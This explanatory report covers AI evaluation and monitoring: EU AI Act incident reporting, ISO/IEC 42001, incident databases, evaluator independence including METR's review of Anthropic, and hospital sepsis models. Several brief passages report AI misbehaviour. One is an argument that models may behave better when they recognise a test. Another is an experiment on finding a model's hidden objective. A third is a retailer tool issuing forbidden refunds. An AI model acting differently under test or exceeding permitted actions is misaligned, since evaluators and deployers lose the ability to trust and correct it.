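Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

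The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets this definition. A drop in accuracy or a few hours of downtime counts as a malfunction, but the provider has to report it only if it leads to one of the listed harms, so near misses are not reportable. An indirect link is enough, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor who relies on it gives the wrong treatment. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Infringements of fundamental rights are reportable only if they are significant and large-scale, such as when a hiring system excludes candidates by gender or ethnicity.

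| Serious incident | Latest report after the provider becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement affecting several EU countries | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other | 15 days |

These are outer limits, because the provider must report immediately. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

Suppose that on March 6, 2028, a recruiter at the retailer finds that the tool has passed 60 of 1,000 women and 240 of 1,000 men to the next round. The gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove discrimination, since the applicants may have differed in experience. If the retailer concludes that this is a serious incident, it must immediately inform the supplier, and then the authority. The European Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the supplier learns of the incident on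 March 7, its report is due by March 22. If the supplier doesn't answer the retailer within 24 hours, its duties pass to the retailer.

The supplier must investigate without delay, but it must notify the authority before altering the tool in a way that could obscure the cause. The draft lists software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified log files as examples of such changes. This rule can delay a repair. In the meantime, the retailer can stop using the tool, while the supplier saves a complete copy and notifies the authority before installing a fix. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

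Some providers report elsewhere. A company that builds both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model behind it usually reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Where another EU law already requires equivalent reports, the AI Act requires providers to report only infringements of fundamental rights. Electricity and water companies, for example, must already give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a further month. Under the draft, they would report to the AI Act authority only in cases such as an AI system systematically cutting off power to poor neighbourhoods. The Act's two-day deadline for infrastructure would therefore rarely apply.

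### When the duties begin

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. The core requirements now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 to the products in Annex I. Machinery follows a separate route. Providers of Annex III systems may therefore get the guidance on monitoring plans only three months before they need it.

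The postponement names Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems, the technical requirements such as logging, and the duties of providers and deployers. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, and the new regulation sets no date for them. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general starting date is still August 2, 2026, except where the law sets another. Readers of the law therefore disagree about whether providers already have to monitor their systems and report incidents.

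Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists both articles as applicable since August 2, 2026, in *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*. If so, a law intended to delay the rules brought these two forward by a year for Annex I products, whose duties were originally due in August 2027. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a web page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, instead gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the starting dates for incident reports, though it still describes the incident guidance as a draft. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the same dates for provider and deployer obligations in general but doesn't discuss the two articles.

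Two of the Commission's own pages point to the later dates, though neither mentions Article 72 or 73. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists four areas in which enforcement began in August 2026: general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy. It gives December 2027 and August 2028 for the rules on high-risk systems, as do the Commission's answers to frequent questions. In September 2025, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* gave August 2026 as the start of incident reporting, but that was before the postponement.

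The later dates fit the structure of the law better. Section 1 contains Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, Articles 72 and 73 have no legally defined set of systems to cover. Article 72 also requires providers to check compliance with technical requirements that don't apply yet. The main argument for the earlier date is that legislators listed exactly what they were postponing and left these two articles out.

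The dispute may make little practical difference. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the Chapter III date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. This exemption covers the whole regulation except its prohibitions, so read literally, it includes Articles 72 and 73. A hiring tool on sale in 2026 would then be exempt from both, whichever starting date is correct.

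The exemption covers a type and model, not just the copies already sold. If the supplier lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it can still sell the same design in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements. A significant change of design ends the exemption, which gives suppliers a reason not to change old designs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The Commission's FAQ page still lists the old cut-off of August 2, 2026 for existing systems.

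### ISO/IEC 42001

An organisation that wants a routine for systems the Act doesn't cover, such as the insurer's fraud model, can use ISO/IEC 42001. This voluntary international standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for running its AI. The organisation must decide what to monitor, how and when, and who evaluates the results. It must also conduct internal audits and have senior managers review the system regularly. When something goes wrong, it must deal with the consequences, find the cause, look for similar problems elsewhere, and check that the correction worked. An annex lists controls, including monitoring in operation, event logs and a plan for telling users about incidents.

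Independent auditors can certify an organisation against the standard. A certificate shows that the organisation has a working procedure, but it doesn't show that any particular AI system is accurate. The retailer could hold one while its assistant fails in 8% of conversations, if it measures the failures and handles them under its own rules. The certificate also doesn't create a legal presumption that a high-risk system complies with the AI Act, which comes only from meeting harmonised European standards listed in the EU's Official Journal.

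### Incident databases

Organisations can also learn from others' failures. The AI Incident Database, open to the public since 2020, collects submitted reports, mostly news articles, and its editors group those about the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort news stories about AI incidents. The OECD distinguishes incidents, in which AI caused harm, from hazards, in which it could have. The retailer could search both collections for failures of hiring tools before buying one, and turn what it finds into test cases.

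Because both collections depend heavily on news coverage, their counts don't measure how common each kind of failure is. Suppose chatbots embarrass well-known companies 1,000 times a year and journalists report one case in ten, while insurers' models wrongly delay 50,000 claims and journalists report one in 1,000. A database would contain 100 chatbot incidents and 50 delayed claims, although delayed claims are 50 times as common. If journalists start covering twice as large a share of failures, the number of entries will double even if AI systems fail no more often. The databases also don't record how often people use each kind of system, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

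Reports under Article 73 won't depend on journalists, but they will cover only serious harm from high-risk systems, and the Act doesn't require authorities to publish them.

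## The staff, access and independence that evaluation needs

The retailer stopped the forbidden refunds half an hour after the warning because it had prepared for one. The engineer on duty had traces, a test environment for checking her explanation, and the authority to turn off the refund tool. Many organisations lack some of these. Those that have them must still decide how much of the evaluation to do themselves, because their own staff may have reasons to overlook a fault and outsiders may be unable to see it.

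### Skills, data and authority

Evaluation needs people who know the subject. An experienced help-desk worker sees at once that an answer gives last year's return period, and a claims investigator recognises a doctored invoice. A programmer would probably miss both. The team also needs someone who knows enough statistics to notice that running the same 80 scripts five times doesn't produce 400 independent results, and engineers who can record each conversation and link it to what happened later.

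Another department often holds the records of what happened later. The retailer's customer-service staff hold the complaints and its warehouse holds the returns, so a senior manager has to arrange access to both. In four of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues ran, practitioners described obstacles to recording outcomes. One team wanted customers' feedback, but its product had no place to ask for it.

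Computing can be cheap. Running 400 test conversations five times each costs 60 euros for each new version of the assistant, at two cents a run plus one cent for grading. The same number of runs would cost about 4,000 euros for an agent whose longer tasks cost two euros a run.

Evaluators need either the power to stop a release or direct access to someone who has it. Giving them this authority costs nothing, but organisations can easily forget to do it. Some of OpenAI's experts sensed something was wrong with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and the company released it anyway.

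### What practitioners report

The 2025 survey by Naveed and colleagues covered 91 practitioners in 11 countries, two-thirds of them in teams of at most ten people. Of these practitioners, 77% said they monitored their systems in production: 47% mostly with automated tools, 19% by hand, 9% through users' feedback and 2% with a mixture. Finding and fixing a problem usually took one or two days for 44% of them and at least three days for about 40%. Of the difficulties they described, 40% concerned the extra work of monitoring, such as learning tools, labelling data and handling false alarms. People who monitored generative AI often did so by hand because they couldn't find suitable tools.

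Three-quarters of the people who monitored had run into problems in production, compared with about half of those who didn't. This may be because people without monitoring fail to notice problems, or because people start monitoring after they have had some.

The 77% is probably too high for organisations in general. Naveed and colleagues recruited 63 respondents through social media and direct messages, and 28 through a paid survey site. People who care about monitoring are more likely to answer questions about it. They also cite a survey of 188 practitioners in which most models in production went unmonitored.

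Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people in six organisations. Six of the groups tracked their models' predictions, but only four tracked outcomes such as sales or prevented losses. Five groups lacked a systematic overview of how data flowed through their systems, and one team spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a fault to a changed setting. Five groups relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", one participant said. Only two of the 37 came from the business side, so the study has little evidence on how the experts who notice odd outputs feel about being relied on in this way.

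Participants in the NIST workshops, who included about 200 outside experts as well as federal staff, gave reasons for some of these gaps. The workshops collected opinions and did not measure costs. Participants told Rao and colleagues that firms may avoid monitoring because of its cost, which rises when people have to review outputs. They also reported trouble hiring experts and training existing staff, and one warned that a shortage of experts could lead to "blind spots and overconfidence". Procedures can delay a study with users or a new employee's start by months.

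Suppliers gain by releasing products quickly and have little reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. Few organisations benefit from reporting their own incidents. Trade secrets, privacy law and promises to business customers limit what developers and deployers can tell each other. A deployer often can't see what an outside application does with its data, and some employers don't know which AI tools their staff use, because staff work through personal accounts.

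### A review budget for the assistant

The retailer can work out how much human review it needs from the precision it wants. Suppose that 9% of conversations fail, reading one takes five minutes, and the grader scores 10,000 conversations and disagrees with staff as often as before. Solving the earlier formula for the number of human checks gives

checks = variance of the differences / (margin² / 3.84 − variance of the grader's verdicts / 10,000)

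For a margin of two percentage points, this is 0.044 / (0.0004 / 3.84 − 0.056 / 10,000), or about 450.

| Margin of error | Staff alone | Staff with the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 200 checks, 17 hours | 110 checks, 9 hours |
| 3 points | 350 checks, 29 hours | 190 checks, 16 hours |
| 2 points | 790 checks, 66 hours | 450 checks, 38 hours |
| 1 point | 3,150 checks, 263 hours | 2,180 checks, 182 hours |

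With a margin of two points each month, the retailer would notice a rise in failures from 8% to 12% but probably not one from 8% to 9%. If it needs a margin of one point, it should have the grader score all 50,000 conversations. That costs another 400 euros and saves about 33 hours of reading.

About 45 of the 450 randomly sampled conversations will be in Polish, so the retailer adds 155 more Polish conversations to measure the failure rate for Polish customers to within four percentage points. It must keep these additions separate from the main sample, or Polish would count too heavily in the overall failure rate.

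| Monthly task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Read a random 450 conversations | 38 |
| Have a second person read 90 of them | 8 |
| Read 155 more conversations in Polish | 13 |
| Trace 100 complaints, at ten minutes each | 17 |
| Deal with harmless conversations that the filter blocked | 8 |
| Total | 84 |

This is about half of one full-time job. If reviewers cost 35 euros an hour, and an engineer at 60 euros an hour spends 40 hours a month maintaining the tests and alarms, the total including the grader is about 5,400 euros a month, or 11 cents a conversation.

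A small organisation has to do far more evaluation work per case. To get a margin of error of two percentage points without a grader, a shop with 500 conversations a month would have to read about 300 of them, while the retailer reads under 2% of its own. Well-resourced hospitals have a similar advantage over other hospitals.

### Developer, deployer or third party

The three possible evaluators know different things and have different reasons to look away.

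| Evaluator | What it can see | What it often can't see | What it has reason to overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training data and earlier test results | How customers use the system, and the true outcomes | Faults that would delay a sale or a release |
| Deployer | Its own cases, outcomes, complaints and staff | Training data and the supplier's silent changes | Faults that make a purchase look like a mistake |
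| Third party | Whatever the contract allows, and often several clients' systems | Daily operation, and anything the client withholds | Faults that might cost it the next contract |

For everyday work, evaluation by the deployer has strong advantages. NIST's workshops found that monitoring depends heavily on the particular use, and Naveed and colleagues found that practitioners often write their own scripts because tools for their field are scarce. In-house staff can also keep test questions and customers' data private and repair a fault on the day they find it. If a fault begins at a random time, a yearly audit finds it after six months on average, while a daily check can find it within a day. *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals* (Wang, 2026), a TechRadar opinion piece, presents in-house evaluation as a competitive advantage.

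An organisation can reduce its own bias by setting the criteria before anyone sees results, hiding from reviewers which version produced an answer, and having the evaluators report to a manager who isn't responsible for the product. These measures do less to convince a job applicant, a regulator or a prospective customer, who can't verify that anyone followed them. One workshop participant asked how to trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures".

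The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a supplier could commission a narrow test that its product is sure to pass, then cite the result whenever a customer complains.

### Levels of access

What outsiders can learn about an AI system depends on the access its developer or deployer gives them. This applies, for example, to an evaluator who wants to know whether the retailer's hiring tool discriminates against women.

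| Access | What the evaluator gets | What she could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | An account with which to send test applications | Whether changing a woman's name to a man's raises the score |
| Logs | Records of real applications and decisions | Whether women who applied fared worse, and since when |
| Internals | The model's parameters, intermediate values and training data | Whether the model infers gender from details such as a career break |
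| Staff | Interviews and internal documents | Whether the developers knew of the problem |

Even access to outputs depends on the supplier's goodwill. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which reviewed the policies of seven large AI companies, points out that a company can restrict researchers' accounts and that many block certain requests.

Deeper access can decide whether an evaluation succeeds. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need to examine models' internals because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in use. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from such access, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

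Outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

But more access doesn't guarantee an answer, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. Even if the insurer gave an auditor every record it holds, she couldn't calculate the fraud model's sensitivity unless investigators checked a random sample of unflagged claims. Access makes such a test possible, but the test provides evidence only if its result could have gone either way and it is described well enough for someone else to repeat or criticise. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly said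 that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It therefore gives evaluators "employee-like access" and has them publish their conclusions. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace.

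METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models free for the analysis.

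METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The evidence it could publish included scores on a combined benchmark index, which were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader with only these scores could reasonably suspect a much smaller acceleration than METR concluded.

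Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used this right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the confidential details could help other AI developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

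METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

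METR still disagreed with Anthropic under this arrangement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) wrote that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report would probably not have persuaded it that such risks were very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, and recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff about their use of AI.

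In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but would have liked fewer redactions, and suggests that Congress subpoena the company. A regulator or second evaluator with the full report could check METR's interpretation without giving the details to competitors.

### Conflicts of interest

When readers can't see the evidence, the evaluator's independence matters more. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. It says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on their findings. It also says that evaluators should have access equal to that of highly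 privileged employees and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

The letter would allow only time-limited redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information was broader, although its stated reason might have qualified under the letter's terms. The letter would also have companies use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it easier to see how much a conclusion depends on the evaluator.

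Such conditions don't remove every conflict. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how wealthy donors and job changes tie evaluators to the AI industry. For example, the chief executive of one member of the forum had been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the forum's detailed standard, AEF-1. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and its rules let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also can't stop evaluators from softening a report in the hope of being invited to do the next one.

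These ties give evaluators a motive to be lenient but don't prove that they are, and METR's criticism of Anthropic is evidence against leniency in that case. Longer gaps between working for a company and evaluating it would reduce the motive, but would also shrink the already small pool of qualified people. Companies could also pay into a shared fund and let a separate body choose the evaluators, so that no company could punish a critical evaluator by hiring another.

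### Assurance programmes and accreditation

Most organisations that buy outside testing need something closer to a test of the retailer's assistant than to METR's investigation. In 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and Infocomm Media Development Authority ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testers.

The organisers drew four lessons from the pilot. Participants had to work out which risks mattered in their own setting, because general tests didn't identify them. They rarely had suitable test data and often had to create it. Testing only the final output could miss faults in intermediate steps, as with the outdated help page in the kettle example. Language models were useful as graders but needed careful design and comparison with human judgement. These lessons come from volunteers working on a few applications.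 The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show how much outside testing reduced failures.

The UK government's roadmap for trusted third-party AI assurance, published in September 2025, identified problems with the quality of assessors' services, their skills, their access to information and the pace of innovation. The government planned to bring together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, as a step towards certifying or registering individual assessors. The code could improve assessors' conduct, but it couldn't force suppliers to share their logs. The government also planned a skills framework, guidelines on the information that assessors need, and an £11 million innovation fund.

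Accreditation is a check on the organisations that do the checking. A national accreditation body examines whether a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial. The relevant standard depends on the work:

- ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It sets requirements for matters such as the competence of their auditors. It builds on a general standard that forbids certifiers to act as consultants on the management systems they certify.
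- ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing and calibration laboratories in any field. A laboratory must use suitable methods, evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements, keep adequate records and protect its impartiality.

Certification covers procedures, so the retailer needs a testing laboratory if it wants an outsider to measure how often its assistant fails. It must give the laboratory representative conversations and a current returns policy. A laboratory's ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation covers only the activities listed in its scope, so the retailer should check that the list includes the test it wants to buy.

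## Hospitals and medical devices

Hospitals were among the first organisations to discover how much a model's accuracy on their own cases can differ from the developer's test results. Much of the evidence comes from one model that predicts sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Sepsis plays a part in about a third of US hospital deaths. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague.

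### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic health record software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that regularly recalculates every inpatient's risk of sepsis. Epic had developed the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had properly evaluated it.

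In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

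| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis prediction model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case, and clinicians had already begun treating many of the cases it flagged. Of the patients with an alert, 183, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. If staff re-evaluated patients at every alert and counted only sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

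Epic's figures were correct for the way it defined sepsis and its onset. The company identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and left out scores from after the intervention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told Malcom that Epic had built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

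Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later measured how much this timing mattered. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, they scored the same model in three ways on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient went home | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
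| Only those that also came before the first test or treatment for suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model apparently relied on signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. This is a form of leakage, like the investigation date in the insurer's claims file. Early predictions also use less data, which may explain part of the drop.

The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied between hospitals. It did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

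### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in August 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that development had begun in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared. The new model uses an international definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of a sepsis prediction model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. To compare the systems, they found for each one the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

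| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | Precision at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old model ran silently on the same patients and did worse than the new one everywhere, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. Unlike the old model, the new model lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Its AUROC was then 0.80 to 0.90.

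However, a hospital can't copy another's threshold. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many of the patients it now catches. The researchers also calculated the 60% without patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count arrived, when the model gives no reliable score. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of the total (0.7 × 60%).

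In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### A silent trial at Tufts Medicine

Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, ran the second version in silent mode from August to October 2024. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's scores with outcomes in 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. Tufts had not tuned the model and used an alert threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

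The results looked good when counted by patient. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 and caught 62% of the sepsis cases, typically two hours before onset. It gave six false alerts for each correct one. By these figures, it flagged about 4,480 hospital stays in 77 days, or 58 a day. If a nurse spent ten minutes checking each one, this would take almost ten hours a day across the three hospitals.

The same threshold also produced very different results across age groups. Among patients under 34, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of patients without sepsis. Among those over 69, it caught 67% of cases and wrongly flagged 32% of patients without sepsis.

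Counting by patient overstates the model's performance. For a patient with sepsis, this method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and leaves out earlier false alerts. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, which is usually short, so there are few chances for a false alert. The researchers therefore also checked, every hour, whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse who receives the alerts experiences. On this measure, the AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each correct one.

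Many hospitals mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. In Wong and colleagues' simulation, muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, and they recommend some form of muting. At Tufts, the same rule lowered the AUROC to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Tuttle and colleagues think this is because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early on, and the rule then mutes the alert that would have helped. A hospital should therefore test its muting rule along with the model on data from the silent trial, because the rule can change the results as much as the threshold does.

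### Alerts that help define the outcome

After a model goes live, the hospital can keep counting alerts, missed cases and patients without a timely score, but the alerts begin to influence the outcomes. Treatment that prevents an emergency can make a correct warning look false. With sepsis models, a false warning can also look correct. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing, so an alert that prompts those orders can affect whether the patient is counted.

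Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have sepsis. The alerts prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for another 100 of the flagged patients, 30 of whom have organ failure from another cause. The hospital records those 30 as sepsis too, for a total of 230 cases, so measured precision rises from 20% to 23% although the model is no better. Patients with sepsis whom nobody treats aren't counted, so measured sensitivity can also be too high.

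To check for this, the four health systems compared the rate of sepsis before and after the switch and found no significant change. They had already used alerts from the old model, so the new ones changed clinicians' routines less than a first sepsis model would have. The stable rate is reassuring, but some patients may still have gained the sepsis label while others lost it.

A model's accuracy also doesn't show whether its alerts help patients. MetroHealth tested this in a randomised trial of the original model in its emergency department, published in 2022. Staff and pharmacists saw the alerts for one group of patients and not for the other. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with alerts and 3.0 hours without. Evidently, a model with many false alarms can still speed up treatment if someone is assigned to respond, though a trial in one emergency department is weak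 evidence for a general rule.

### Which hospitals check their models

National surveys suggest that most hospitals evaluate at least some of their predictive models, but many don't check all or most of them. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, 65% used predictive models (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*). Of these, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. Local evaluation was more common in hospitals that built their own models, belonged to a larger system or had higher profit margins, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

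The 2024 survey separates hospitals that check all or most of their models from those that check only some. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share checking all or most of their models grew from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The table shows the share of hospitals with predictive AI that checked all or most of their models in 2024.

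| Hospitals | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Using the market-leading record system | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Using other record systems | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Including hospitals that checked only some or a few models raises the totals to 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review from October 2026, understates the share of hospitals that monitor at all, giving it as 58%.

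The kinds of hospitals that check predictive AI least are also the least likely to use it. Only 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of hospitals in a health system. The survey may overstate how well hospitals check their AI, because only about half responded, usually through the chief information officer, and an "evaluation" could be anything from a silent trial to a few hours' work in a spreadsheet. In addition, 21% of respondents didn't know whether anyone had checked for bias.

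The surveyed evaluations cover predictive models, but generative AI has spread faster. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that the share of hospitals using generative AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes. AUROC doesn't measure whether a note omits an allergy, so hospitals also need methods for scoring free text.

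### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment, but it doesn't review every model a hospital uses. *AI as health care*, by Scott, Prebula and Kontos, describes how the agency has recently relaxed oversight of tools whose recommendations a clinician can review independently. A hospital's own checks matter even more for these tools.

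A maker normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to an authorised device. For a model that improves with new data, this could mean a review for every retraining. In 2022, Congress therefore gave the FDA the power to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. For example, a company whose software flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays could use such a plan to seek approval in advance for retraining the software as hospitals buy new scanners.

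1. The company describes the planned change: retraining on images from new scanners, for the same patients and the same purpose.
2. It writes a protocol for the change. This covers how it will collect the images, retrain the model, test it and tell users. The protocol might require the new version to catch at least 90% of collapsed lungs for every type of scanner and to lose no more than one percentage point of specificity.
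3. It assesses the benefits and risks, such as the risk that the model improves on new scanners and gets worse on old ones.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
5. The company retrains and tests the model as agreed. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another submission and keeps a record of the results.

If the new version catches 93% of collapsed lungs but its specificity falls from 88% to 84%, the company can't release it under the plan. The company also can't use the plan to add tumour detection, because that would be a new purpose. An FDA reviewer explained this route at a cardiology conference in March 2026, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The FDA already had guidance on such plans for AI, and its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed final guidance on plans for all kinds of medical devices as a priority.

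A change control plan governs updates the company chooses to make, but it doesn't by itself ensure that anyone notices when an unchanged model gets worse.

### The dispute over monitoring

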